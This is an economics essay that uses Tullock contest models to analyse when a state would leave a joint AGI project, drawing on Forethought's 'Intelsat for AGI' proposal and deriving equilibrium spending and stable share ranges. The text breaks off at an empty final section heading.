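# Contest models of the decision to leave a joint AGI project: decisiveness, the prize spread and the fixed share

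## A fixed share or a contest: the choice a member state faces

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals try to raise their chance of winning a prize by spending resources they cannot get back. Economists use contest models to study patent races, lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars. The same models fit a decision that governments may one day face over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Suppose two states are building AGI together and have agreed how to divide what it yields. One of them comes to believe that it is the stronger partner and would probably win a race against the other. It can keep its agreed share or leave and race.

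In a joint project, several states build AGI together and divide what it yields. Under the agreement, each member receives a fixed share, s, of the project's value, and this share stays the same if the member turns out to be better or worse at AI than expected. A state that leaves runs a solo program and competes with the states it left. A solo program is worth more to a state that is better at AI, so a strong member has more reason to leave than a weak one. How much more depends on how reliably the stronger side wins the contest and how much better winning is than losing.

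### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

No group of states runs a joint AGI project today, but one of the existing proposals is detailed enough to work with. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches an "Intelsat for AGI" and appends a draft treaty in plain English. The name comes from Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its allies ran a satellite network from the 1960s. Forethought published the note as work in progress, and the author expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The note defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise.

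The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would together hold 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to companies and later members, including China. Members would invest in proportion to their equity and collect profits in proportion to their investment.

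Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies have no vote. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, need two-thirds of the vote. The body of the note also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, a condition missing from the draft treaty.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either, so the consequences of leaving have to be inferred from other provisions. Members promise not to train any AI model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of a training run's size) unless the project approves and oversees the run. A country outside the project is in good standing if it respects the same limit and attacks no member. It then receives some of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members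 will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks the limit loses all of this, and the members cut it out of AI-related trade. A state could thus leave and still receive some benefits if it stayed in good standing, but a state that left to build AGI by itself would presumably have to break the limit.

The stronger defences against exit are physical. Half of the computing capacity would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and decryption would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes these measures because the United States might otherwise take full control of the data centres once AGI existed. The voting rules would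 not prevent this, because enforcing the agreement is a major decision that requires a two-thirds majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the vote. Forethought's earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), had left open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

The United States would also have reasons to stay. The 2026 note lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. It adds that the other countries could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips, to supply China instead, or to build an "Airbus for AGI", a rival program modeled on the European aircraft maker. In a contest model, the first two threats make a solo program less effective, and the third creates the opponent it has to beat.

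### How effort turns into odds

Effort is whatever a contestant spends to win. A state that spends 15 is 15 poorer whether it wins or loses. Winning is worth W, losing is worth L, and the difference, W minus L, is the prize spread, D. If winning is worth 100 and losing 10, the prize spread is 90. The states are competing only for the 90, since each gets at least 10 whatever happens.

One state may get more than another from the same spending because it has better researchers, chips or algorithms. The capability ratio, k, is the effective effort the stronger state gets from one unit of spending, divided by what its rival gets. If k = 2, the stronger state gets as much effective effort from spending 15 as its rival gets from spending 30.

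A contest success function is a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into each one's probability of winning. The simplest works like a raffle: effective efforts of 30 and 15 give the first state 30 tickets out of 45, or a two-thirds chance. The Tullock contest generalises the raffle. Write x for the stronger state's effort, y for its rival's and p for the stronger state's probability of winning. Then its odds are

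p / (1 − p) = (k·x / y)^r

which is the same as p = (kx)^r / ((kx)^r + y^r). The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, a name that follows the "decisiveness parameter" of Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*. It governs how strongly a lead in effective effort raises the probability of winning. Let both states spend the same amount, with k = 2. At r = 0 the odds are even and the stronger state wins with probability 1/2, as in a coin toss. At r = 1 the odds are two to one and the probability is 2/3. At r = 2 they are four to one, and it is 4/5. As r grows without limit the larger effective effort wins for certain, and the Tullock contest turns into what economists call an all-pay contest. A rival that spends twice as much cancels the advantage of k = 2 completely, and the probability is then 1/2 at every r.

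Whether k is inside or outside the power matters. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) gives a version in which each contestant's advantage is a weight outside the power, which still tilts the odds at r = 0, when effort has no effect. With k inside, the advantage works only through the effect of spending, which seems to describe a lead in AI better.

The formula goes back to Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to capture a privilege, for example through lobbying. Skaperdas derived it from axioms in *Contest success functions* (1996). The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that two contestants' chances relative to each other depend only on their own efforts, not on a third contestant's. The ratio form follows if, in addition, more effort always means a better chance, equal efforts give equal chances,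 and multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances. Clark and Riis dropped the equal-treatment axiom in 1998, which allows k to differ from 1.

Yu (2025) points out in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that these proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two, so they do not cover a contest between two states. Models of research give better support for the two-state formula. Jia and colleagues summarise a 2003 result by Baye and Hoppe about a tournament in which each firm pays for a number of parallel experiments and the best design takes the market. This tournament is a Tullock contest with r = 1, except that experiments come in whole numbers. As in the raffle, every experiment is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm with twice as many experiments as another is twice as likely to win.

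The ratio form could mislead in the AGI case because it leaves out headstarts, which are advantages that exist before anyone spends anything. Yu gives an example in which each of three contestants has one free ticket on top of its effort. With efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the first contestant wins with probability 1/2. If everyone doubles their effort, that probability rises to 5/9, so the scale of spending matters, as it does not in the ratio form. A state that left with a copy of the joint project's model weights would have a headstart of this sort, which a multiplier like k can only approximate.

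The other problem is that under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to an opponent that spends anything at all, as Hirshleifer (1989) observed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In such a model nobody ever gives up or stays at peace, because if both sides spend nothing, any small outlay raises the spender's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer proposed making the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still wins about 7% of the time. If a rival state would concede like this when its partner left, the ratio form exaggerates the rival's resistance and makes leaving look worse than it is. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes under close to ideal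 conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference form suited less ideal ones. It's not obvious which kind an AGI race would resemble.

### When leaving beats the share

The solo payoff, which is what a state can expect from a solo program, is L plus the probability of winning times the prize spread, minus the effort. If W = 100, L = 10, k = 2 and r = 1, and each state spends 15, the stronger state expects 10 + (2/3 × 90) − 15 = 55. The 15 is only illustrative, because the amount rational states would spend depends on k and r.

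Dividing the difference between the solo payoff and L by the prize spread, D, removes the scale of the prize and gives the net contest value, u. In the example, u is (55 − 10) / 90 = 0.5. The solo payoff for any contest is L + uD.

After a contest, one state holds W and the other holds L, so together they have W + L before subtracting what they spent. The joint project is worth W + L + G, where G is the gain from cooperation. Forethought lists several factors that would contribute to G. A coalition might have a larger lead over outsiders, and so more room to pause at a dangerous stage, and it would be under less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But it would also be more bureaucratic, and more people could leak its secrets, so G could be negative. With G = 10 in the example, the project is worth 120.

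A state should leave if

L + uD > s(W + L + G)

With a half share, the stronger state gets 60 by staying and 55 by leaving, so it stays. With a 45% share, it would get only 54 by staying, so it would leave. If G is zero and the split is equal, the condition reduces to u > 1/2. In the table, only the decisiveness of the contest changes, while the prize, project and efforts stay the same.

| Decisiveness (r) | Stronger state's chance of winning | Solo payoff | Net contest value (u) | Smallest share that keeps it in |
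|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 40 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 55 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 2 | 4/5 | 67 | 0.63 | 56% |

A share of 52%, the American figure in the Intelsat for AGI proposal, would keep this state in the project at r = 1 but not at r = 2. The example uses invented numbers and the real proposal has nine founders, so no conclusion about the United States follows from it. But the same share can be generous or inadequate depending on r, a feature of the contest that the treaty does not control.

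An agreement has internal stability when no member gains by leaving, given how the others would react. The half share at r = 1 meets this condition because it gives each state 60, more than the solo payoff of 55 for the stronger state or 10 + (1/3 × 90) − 15 = 25 for the weaker one. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the idea to a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels by d'Aspremont and others. Barrett, and Carraro and Siniscalco, applied it to climate treaties in the early 1990s and found that typically only two or three countries would sign without extra incentives. This result does not carry over directly to an AGI project, because a state that leaves has to race the members it left, whereas a country outside a climate treaty still enjoys the cleaner air that the signatories pay for.

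In large agreements, much depends on how the other members are assumed to react when one leaves. Grabisch and colleagues explain that researchers in one tradition assume the remaining members carry on together, while those in another assume the whole agreement collapses, and the two groups reach opposite conclusions about how many countries will cooperate. With two members, no such assumption is needed, because the exit of either one ends the project.

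### What the condition assumes

The states in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. At r = 1, the solo program in the example has a two-thirds chance of yielding 85 and a one-third chance of yielding −5, after subtracting the 15 the state spends whether it wins or loses. A risk-neutral state values this gamble at its average, 55. Most governments would probably accept a guaranteed payoff somewhat below 55 to avoid the risk of losing, particularly if losing means what Forethought calls total disempowerment. For them, the condition overstates the case for leaving.

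Both states also know k. If they didn't, overconfidence alone can break up a project that suits everyone. For example, if the stronger state believed its capability ratio was 3 when it was really 2, it would estimate its chance of winning at 3/4 and its solo payoff at 62.5, and it would give up a half share worth 60 for a solo program actually worth 55.

There is only one contest, and a state that leaves the project cannot rejoin. W and L do not depend on how much anyone spends, although *The theory of contests*, a survey, defines a contest broadly enough to allow a prize that depends on the contestants' actions. Assuming a single contest considerably simplifies the Intelsat for AGI design, which sells equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, because each new stage would give members another chance to reconsider whether to stay.

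The most important assumption is that nobody can renegotiate the share. At r = 2 the stronger state's solo payoff is 67 and the weaker state's is 13, a total of 80, compared with 120 from the joint project. The difference of 40 is the cooperation gain of 10 plus the 30 that the two would spend on fighting each other. Any share for the stronger state between 56% and 89% would leave both better off than a contest. An equal split falls outside that range, so the stronger state leaves and together they lose the 40. If the two could bargain freely then, they would presumably settle on a share inside the range. The draft treaty provides for new "definitive arrangements", but the deadline for them is five years after the development of AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. Before then, changing the shares would require an amendment, which needs two-thirds of the vote. To reach two-thirds, the United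 States would need votes from countries whose own shares might shrink.

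## Theory: what a solo program is worth when effort buys better odds

In the example with W = 100, L = 10 and k = 2, each state spent 15 on the contest. At r = 1, rational states would spend more, because when both spend 15, one more unit of effort raises either state's expected winnings by about 1.33. They stop at 20 each, where one more unit adds exactly 1 to either state's expected winnings. The stronger state's solo payoff is then 10 + 60 − 20 = 50, compared with 55 when both spent 15.

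In a Nash equilibrium, neither state could do better by changing its own effort alone. With spending fixed at 15, a more decisive contest always made leaving more attractive, but when the states choose their equilibrium efforts, it can make leaving less attractive. At r = 0, neither state spends anything, because effort can't influence a coin toss, and the solo payoff is 10 + 45 = 55. At r = 1, the solo payoff is only 50, even though the stronger state's chance of winning has risen from one half to two thirds.

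### How much the two states spend

Suppose the stronger state raises its effort by 1%. Its odds of winning go up by about r%, because the Tullock formula raises effort to the power r. An increase of r% in the odds adds about r·p(1 − p) percentage points to the probability of winning, p, and this is worth r·p(1 − p)·D/100. The extra effort costs x/100. The state should keep spending until the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens at

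x = r·p(1 − p)·D

The weaker state wins with probability 1 − p. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves their product unchanged, so the same calculation gives

y = r·p(1 − p)·D

The two states therefore spend the same amount, even if one has worse researchers or chips. Both are competing for the same prize spread, and 1% more effort changes the odds by the same proportion whichever state makes it. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, credit the equal-spending result to a 1959 paper by Mills on promotional competition.

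Equal spending cancels out of the odds, which become k^r to one. That gives

p = k^r / (1 + k^r)

Subtracting the spending, as a fraction of D, from the probability of winning gives each state's u:

- stronger state: u = p − r·p(1 − p) = p[1 − r(1 − p)]
- weaker state: u = (1 − p) − r·p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − rp)

With k = 2 and r = 1, p is 2/3 and each state spends 2/9 of the prize spread D, or 20 when D = 90. When k = 1, the spending formula simplifies to rD/4. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) derives the same result for two equal contestants.

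Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001) begins by disputing the assumption, then common among economists, that contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth. He objected that average and marginal cost need not be the same. In a contest between equals at r = 1, each state spends a quarter of the prize spread D and gets an even chance of winning it. The last unit each state spends adds one unit to its expected winnings, but the average return is two units per unit spent. Together the states spend 2r·p(1 − p)·D. When r is at most 1, this is at most half of D, and the unspent remainder makes a solo program worth something.

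Tullock dealt with unequal contestants only briefly. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, analysed them for a range of values of r, although his contestants differ in how much they value the prize, not in capability. The two kinds of inequality are interchangeable. A state with k = 2 needs only half as much spending for each unit of effective effort, so it chooses the same effective effort as a state with k = 1 and a prize worth twice as much. Nti found that when the favourite values the prize more, it makes more effort and the underdog makes less. When the states differ in capability instead, this result applies to effective effort. With D = 90 and r = 1, an increase in k from 2 to 3 reduces each state's spending from 20 to about 17. The stronger state's effective effort still rises from 40 to about 51, because each unit of spending now produces more of it, while its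 rival's falls from 20 to about 17.

The formulas hold while r is at most 1 + k^(−r). A state can always spend nothing and settle for L, so it won't accept a net contest value below zero, and the weaker state's value would be negative if rp were greater than 1. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that this is the only restriction. The limit is r = 2 for equal states, about 1.38 at k = 2 and about 1.25 at k = 3. Above it, the states' efforts are no longer predictable and a different analysis is needed. The limit is above 1 for every k, so the formulas always hold when r is at most 1.

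This assurance applies to a single contest. States racing to AGI might compete on several fronts at once, for example over chips, researchers and algorithms. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two players with different effort costs who compete in several simultaneous Tullock contests. When there are three contests and the prizes depend only on how many each player wins, the paper's result guarantees a unique equilibrium with predictable efforts only for r up to 1/2.

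### Better odds and higher costs

Greater decisiveness raises the stronger state's payoff by increasing its chance of winning. But it also usually lowers the payoff by leading both states to spend more, because effort makes more difference to the result. The table shows both effects, calculated from the standard formulas above, with spending and net contest values as fractions of the prize spread.

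| Capability ratio (k) | Decisiveness (r) | Stronger state's chance of winning | Spending by each state | u, stronger state | u, weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.116 | 0.518 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.063 |
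| 5 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.107 | 0.584 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.694 | 0.028 |

When the two states are equally strong, greater decisiveness raises their spending without changing their odds, because each matches the other's effort. Moving from r = 0.5 to r = 1 doubles what they spend. At k = 2, the same move raises the stronger state's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, but its spending rises by 10% of the prize spread, so it ends up slightly worse off. At k = 3, its chance of winning rises by 12 points and its spending by 7% of the spread, so it comes out ahead. The weaker state loses from greater decisiveness at every k in the table.

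Near r = 0, the dividing line between these cases is k = e, or about 2.72. At r = 0, every state has even odds and spends nothing, so u = 0.5. A small increase in r raises the stronger state's probability of winning by ln(k)/4 times the increase, where ln is the natural logarithm, and raises its spending by a quarter of the increase. The stronger state therefore gains only if ln(k) is greater than 1, which means that k must exceed e. A state with twice its rival's capability would prefer even odds and no spending to a slightly decisive contest, even though it would be the favourite in that contest.

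The dividing line moves down as the contest becomes more decisive. By r = 1, a further increase in r benefits the stronger state if k is above about 2.09. A state with k = 2.5 lies between the dividing lines for r = 0 and r = 1. Its net contest value starts at 0.5, dips to about 0.494 around r = 0.4 and recovers to 0.51 at r = 1. These changes are too small to detect in a real contest. For capability ratios between about 2 and 3, increasing decisiveness from 0 to 1 hardly changes what a solo program is worth to the stronger state, but it greatly changes what the program is worth to the weaker one.

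Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, shows that total effort rises with decisiveness, r, up to a point and then falls. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, found that effort peaks at a lower r when the contestants' abilities are further apart. In the formula for spending, if r rises while k stays the same, spending peaks when the stronger state's chance of winning reaches about 82%. Beyond that, the contest is so lopsided that neither side has much to gain from extra effort. With k = 10, the peak comes at r = 0.67. With k = 3, the chance of winning is only 75% at r = 1, so spending rises with r all the way up to r = 1.

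These results depend on k being inside the power. Häfner and Nöldeke instead put a fixed weight outside the power, so the stronger state's odds at equal spending are the same at every r, and greater decisiveness only raises spending without improving its chances. With a weight of three to one, the state's net contest value would be close to 0.75 at very low r and would fall to 0.5625 at r = 1. With k = 3 inside the power, the value rises from 0.5 to the same 0.5625. A state promised 60% of the project would therefore leave under the fixed weight if r were low enough, but with k inside the power it would stay at every r up to 1.

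A state that left with a nearly finished model might have an advantage even where further spending achieved little. A weight outside the exponent would describe that part of its lead better.

### How capable a state must be to reject an equal share

Suppose for now that G and L are both zero, so the project is worth exactly the prize spread. The condition for leaving an equal split is then u > 1/2, as before.

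At r = 1, the stronger state's u simplifies to p². Setting p² equal to 1/2 gives p = 0.707, which corresponds to k = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. At r = 0.5, the condition becomes p² + p = 1, which gives p = 0.618 and k of about 2.62. As r approaches zero, the threshold for k approaches e, or about 2.72. So for r up to 1, a state should give up an equal share only if it is at least 2.4 to 2.7 times as capable as its partner, depending on r.

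This is a fairly high bar. At r = 1, a state with k = 2 would win the race two times in three but should still stay in an equal split, because it would spend effort worth 22% of the prize spread on the race. A government that compared its chance of winning with its share, and ignored that effort, would leave far too readily. At r = 1, it would leave an equal split at any k above 1.

Even a correct decision to leave can be very wasteful. At k = 3 and r = 1, the stronger state improves its position from 0.5 to 0.5625 by leaving an equal split, a gain of about 6% of the prize spread. Its partner drops from 0.5 to 0.0625, a loss of about 44%. The net loss of 37.5% equals the two states' combined effort in the race.

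The stronger state could also misjudge how its rival would respond. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) sets out the standard model, in which both contestants make less effort as they become more unequal, and suggests that abler contestants may fail to anticipate how far their weaker opponents cut back. Suppose a state with k = 3 at r = 1 expects its rival to spend a quarter of the prize spread, as an equal would. It would plan to spend about 0.21 and would value its solo program at 0.51. In equilibrium the rival would spend only 0.19, and the program would be worth about 0.56. If the state were offered a 53% share of the joint project, it would therefore stay when it would do better to leave.

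The threshold also leaves out ties. Two programs could reach AGI within weeks of each other, and something other than effort might then decide who gets the prize. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, add ties to the Tullock contest and find that both sides make less effort when a tie is more likely to be broken in the stronger side's favor. The stronger state benefits because it wins more often and makes less effort.

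One of the formulas they analyse shows how much it matters who benefits from draws. With k = 2, r = 1 and a 30% chance of a draw, the stronger state's net contest value is 0.64 if every draw goes to it, so it should leave a joint project that splits the prize equally. If every draw goes to the weaker state, the value is 0.25. If a coin toss settles draws, it is 0.445, almost the same as the 0.444 in a contest without draws. Draws can therefore be ignored if they favour neither side. But if the stronger state also has the larger army or more chips to run its AGI on, draws would probably favour it, and then the threshold of 2.4 is too high.

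### What happens when the weaker state's share is too small

The stronger state may negotiate more than an equal share. If it has k = 3 and has secured 90% of the project, with G and L still at zero, it has no reason to leave, because its solo program would be worth only 0.52 of the prize spread at r = 0.5 and 0.56 at r = 1.

The weaker state has a 10% share of the joint project. At r = 0.5 its net contest value is 0.25, so it should leave, even though it would lose the race 63% of the time. At r = 1 its net contest value is only 0.0625, so it should stay. The two options are equal at r of about 0.88. A weak state with a small share is thus more likely to leave when the contest is less decisive, because a low r gives it a reasonable chance of winning for little money, and that chance is worth more than its share.

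Greater decisiveness can also break up a project. If the stronger state's share were 54% instead of 90%, with k still 3, it would stay at r = 0.5 and leave at r = 1. Its partner, with 46%, would stay in both cases. Predicting whether a project will hold together therefore requires knowing both r and which member is getting less than it could win.

### The shares that keep both states in

Add the two net contest values and the probabilities of winning sum to 1, leaving

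1 − 2r·p(1 − p)

The subtracted term is the two states' combined spending. It is positive whenever r is above zero, so the two solo programs together are worth less than the joint project, and both states prefer some split to a contest. At k = 3 and r = 1, the stronger state needs a share of at least 56.25% and the weaker one at least 6.25%, so any share for the stronger state between 56.25% and 93.75% keeps both in the joint project. At r = 0.5, the range is 51.8% to 75%.

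In this model, therefore, a member leaves only when its share does not match its capability. A positive G would widen the range of acceptable shares further.

The stronger state's minimum share is p minus one state's spending, and its maximum is p plus the same amount, so the midpoint of the range is p. At k = 3 and r = 1, the stronger state would win a race 75% of the time, and giving it a 75% share leaves each state better off than racing would, by 18.75% of the prize spread. Dividing the prize spread in proportion to each member's chance of winning a race therefore equally divides the savings from not racing, and leaves the most room for error in either direction.

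The members agree on a fixed share before they know how capable each of them will turn out to be, so the share has to work even if their estimates are wrong. The next table starts from a given share and shows the range of capability ratios at which both states stay. The weaker state leaves if the ratio is below this range, and the stronger state leaves if it is above. The figures again come from the standard formulas, with G and L set to zero.

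| Stronger state's share | Both stay at r = 0.5 if k is | Both stay at r = 1 if k is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 2.62 | 1 to 2.41 |
| 60% | 1 to 5.67 | 1 to 3.44 |
| 70% | 1.88 to 13.3 | 1 to 5.12 |
| 80% | 5.13 to 37.8 | 1.24 to 8.47 |
| 90% | 23.6 to 187 | 2.16 to 18.5 |

Decisiveness hardly affects the threshold for leaving an equal split, but it affects the threshold for lopsided splits a great deal. A state with a 70% share should leave at k = 5.12 if r = 1, but should stay until k is above 13 if r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, even a state with 20 times its partner's capability could not take 90% without making the partner leave. No capability ratio makes a 90% share safe at both values of r.

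If the members know which of them is stronger but not by how much, and r could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, giving the stronger member a 62.5% share keeps both in the project for any k from 1 to about 3.8, while an equal split does so only for k from 1 to 2.4. But if they can't tell in advance which of them will be ahead, an equal split has the advantage of treating a lead by either one the same way.

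Suppose instead that the members know k and are unsure only about r. At k = 3, any fixed share between 56.25% and 75% holds the project together for all values of r from 0.5 to 1. This range of shares narrows as the gap in capability widens. Above k of about 14 it disappears, and no fixed share would hold the project together for all those values of r, even if the members knew k exactly.

Members negotiating over shares would presumably make claims about how well they could do alone, and theory offers little help in checking those claims. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that any two positive payoffs that add up to less than the prize are the equilibrium payoffs of some Tullock contest, and that exactly one combination of relative advantage and decisiveness produces them. Suppose the stronger state says its solo program is worth 50% of the prize spread, and the weaker one says its own is worth 20%.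 Together, these claims imply that the stronger state's chance of winning is p = 0.65, decisiveness r is about 0.66 and relative advantage k is about 2.6. The model allows all of these values, so each member could dispute the other's claim only with evidence about actual capabilities and about how reliably a lead in effort wins such races.

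## Theory: what changes when the larger effort wins for certain

At r = 2, the formulas for predictable efforts no longer hold. Under them, with k = 2, the weaker state would lose 12% of the prize spread, D, on average, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if it never competed, the stronger state would cut its spending to almost nothing, and a small effort by the weaker state would then be worth making.

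Equilibrium then requires at least one state to choose its effort unpredictably. This is easiest to see in an all-pay contest, where the larger effective effort wins for certain. The payoffs in that contest also apply at every r from 2 upwards.

### Why neither state can be predictable

Suppose again that the prize spread is 90 and k = 2, and that the weaker state plans to spend 30. The stronger state can beat it by spending slightly more than 15. The weaker state would then lose its 30 for nothing, so it should either drop out or spend a little more, and if it does spend more, so should the stronger state. The escalation ends when the weaker state reaches 90, because it won't spend more than winning is worth. The stronger state is then spending 45, and the weaker state does best to drop out. The stronger state now has no reason to spend 45 against a rival that spends nothing. But if the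 stronger state cuts its spending to 1, the weaker state can win by spending slightly more than 2, and the escalation starts again.

Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* gives a more general argument. Suppose a state chose one particular positive effort with some definite probability, such as one time in ten. If its rival also chose that effort with a definite probability, they would sometimes tie, and either could turn the ties into wins by adding a tiny amount. If the rival did not, it would avoid efforts just below that level, because a slightly higher effort would also beat the state when it chose that level. The state could then trim its effort without losing any more often. In either case one state could gain by changing its effort, so each has to spread its positive efforts over a range. A state can choose only zero with a definite probability, and only one of the two can do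 so.

### How the two states randomise

A state that chooses its effort at random, with set probabilities, is playing a mixed strategy. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contenders who place different values on the same prize, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, credit them with the solution for the unequal case. Because a lead in capability works like a higher valuation, the same solution covers two states with capability ratio k:

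- The stronger state spends a random amount between 0 and D/k, with every amount equally likely.
- The weaker state stays out with probability 1 − 1/k. Otherwise it spends a random amount between 0 and D, with every amount equally likely.

With D = 90 and k = 2, the stronger state spends anything from 0 to 45. Each extra unit the weaker state spends adds half a unit to the spending it can beat, which raises its chance of winning by 1/90. That gain is worth exactly 1, the same as the unit spent, so the weaker state breaks even at any amount up to 90. The weaker state stays out half the time and otherwise spends anything from 0 to 90. Each extra unit the stronger state spends adds two units of effective effort, which beats the weaker state in a further 2/90 of the cases where the weaker state competes. Because the weaker state competes only half the time, the gain is again 1/90 of the prize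 spread, or exactly 1. Neither state can therefore do better by changing its behaviour alone.

The stronger state wins half the time because nobody opposes it, and it wins half of the remaining contests, so it wins three times in four. It spends 22.5 on average, a quarter of the prize spread. What it nets is 67.5 − 22.5 = 45, half the prize spread, and its solo payoff is 55. The weaker state also spends 22.5 on average, and it wins 22.5 on average, so its solo payoff is just L, or 10. In general:

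- stronger state: p = 1 − 1/(2k) and u = 1 − 1/k
- weaker state: u = 0
- average spending by each state: D/(2k)

The two states spend equal amounts on average, as they did at lower r. A state with k = 2 gets a payoff of 55, the same as at r = 0, so it does worse at r = 1, where it gets 50, than at either extreme.

The stronger state nets 1 − 1/k because the weaker state will never spend more than D, and the stronger one can match that by spending D/k. It can therefore always guarantee victory and keep the rest. In an all-pay contest the stronger state can spend 45, win outright and have 55 for certain, so caution is no longer a reason to accept a smaller share. This guarantee depends on the rival never spending more than 90. A government that feared losing might spend a good deal more, in which case the stronger state's real advantage is smaller than k suggests.

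The prediction that governments will choose the size of an AI program at random doesn't have to be taken literally. Baye and colleagues point out that several models with uncertainty or incomplete information turn into the all-pay contest as the uncertainty shrinks. On that reading, each state has its own reasons for what it spends, but its rival can't see them well enough to predict the amount. The prediction that a weaker rival often doesn't compete at all is easier to believe. Hillman and Riley use it to explain why few groups actively lobby for a political prize and why they spend so little compared with its value. With k = 5, the weaker state stays out 80% of the time, and the two states together spend only a fifth of the prize spread.

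### Decisive contests that fall short of certainty

At r = 2, a state with twice its rival's effective effort still loses one time in five, yet the payoffs are already those of the all-pay contest. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed that two equal contestants use up the whole prize spread when r is above 2. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found a mixed-strategy equilibrium for a wide class of contests, including ones where the contestants value the prize differently.

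The result for unequal states follows from the one for equals. When equals compete at r = 2 or above, each spends D/2 on average and wins half the time, so both break even. If one state is instead k times as capable as the other, it can make the same effective efforts while spending 1/k as much, or D/(2k) on average. Suppose the weaker state behaves as before with probability 1/k and stays out the rest of the time. The stronger state's average winnings from contested cases are then (1/k) × D/2, which equals its spending, so its profit is what it wins unopposed, (1 − 1/k)D.

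*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* reports that all equilibria have the same payoffs when r is above 2. Members of a joint project who are confident that r is at least 2 therefore don't need to know exactly how decisive a race would be.

That leaves the values of r between 2 and the limit for predictable efforts, which is about 1.38 at k = 2. Wang found an equilibrium for this range in which only the weaker state randomises, and Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that there is no other. The weaker state either stays out or spends one particular amount, (1 − 1/r)D. When it competes it wins with probability 1 − 1/r, so it breaks even. It competes with probability

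q = (1/k)(r − 1)^(−1/r)

The stronger state always spends the same amount, which equals the weaker state's average spending, q(1 − 1/r)D. It also loses with probability q(1 − 1/r). Subtracting both from 1 gives its net contest value:

u = 1 − (2/k)(1 − 1/r)(r − 1)^(−1/r)

At k = 2 and r = 1.5, for example, the weaker state competes about 79% of the time and spends 30 when it does. The stronger state always spends about 23.8, wins 74% of the time and has a solo payoff of 52.4. The formula matches the neighbouring formulas at both ends of its range, since it gives 1 − 1/k at r = 2 and the same value as the formula for predictable efforts at the lower limit.

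The next table, calculated from these formulas, shows what happens to each state as r rises from 1.

| Capability ratio (k) | u, stronger state, r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more | u, weaker state, r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.360 | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
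| 3 | 0.563 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.694 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

A highly decisive contest is very bad for two equal states, which together spend the whole prize spread, but good for a state with a clear lead. At k = 3, moving from r = 1 to r = 2 raises the stronger state's chance of winning from 75% to 83% and cuts its average spending from 19% of the prize spread to 17%, because the rival so often stays out. When k is about 1.62, the stronger state's u is 0.38 both at r = 1 and in the all-pay contest. With a smaller lead, it prefers r = 1.

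### Exit thresholds

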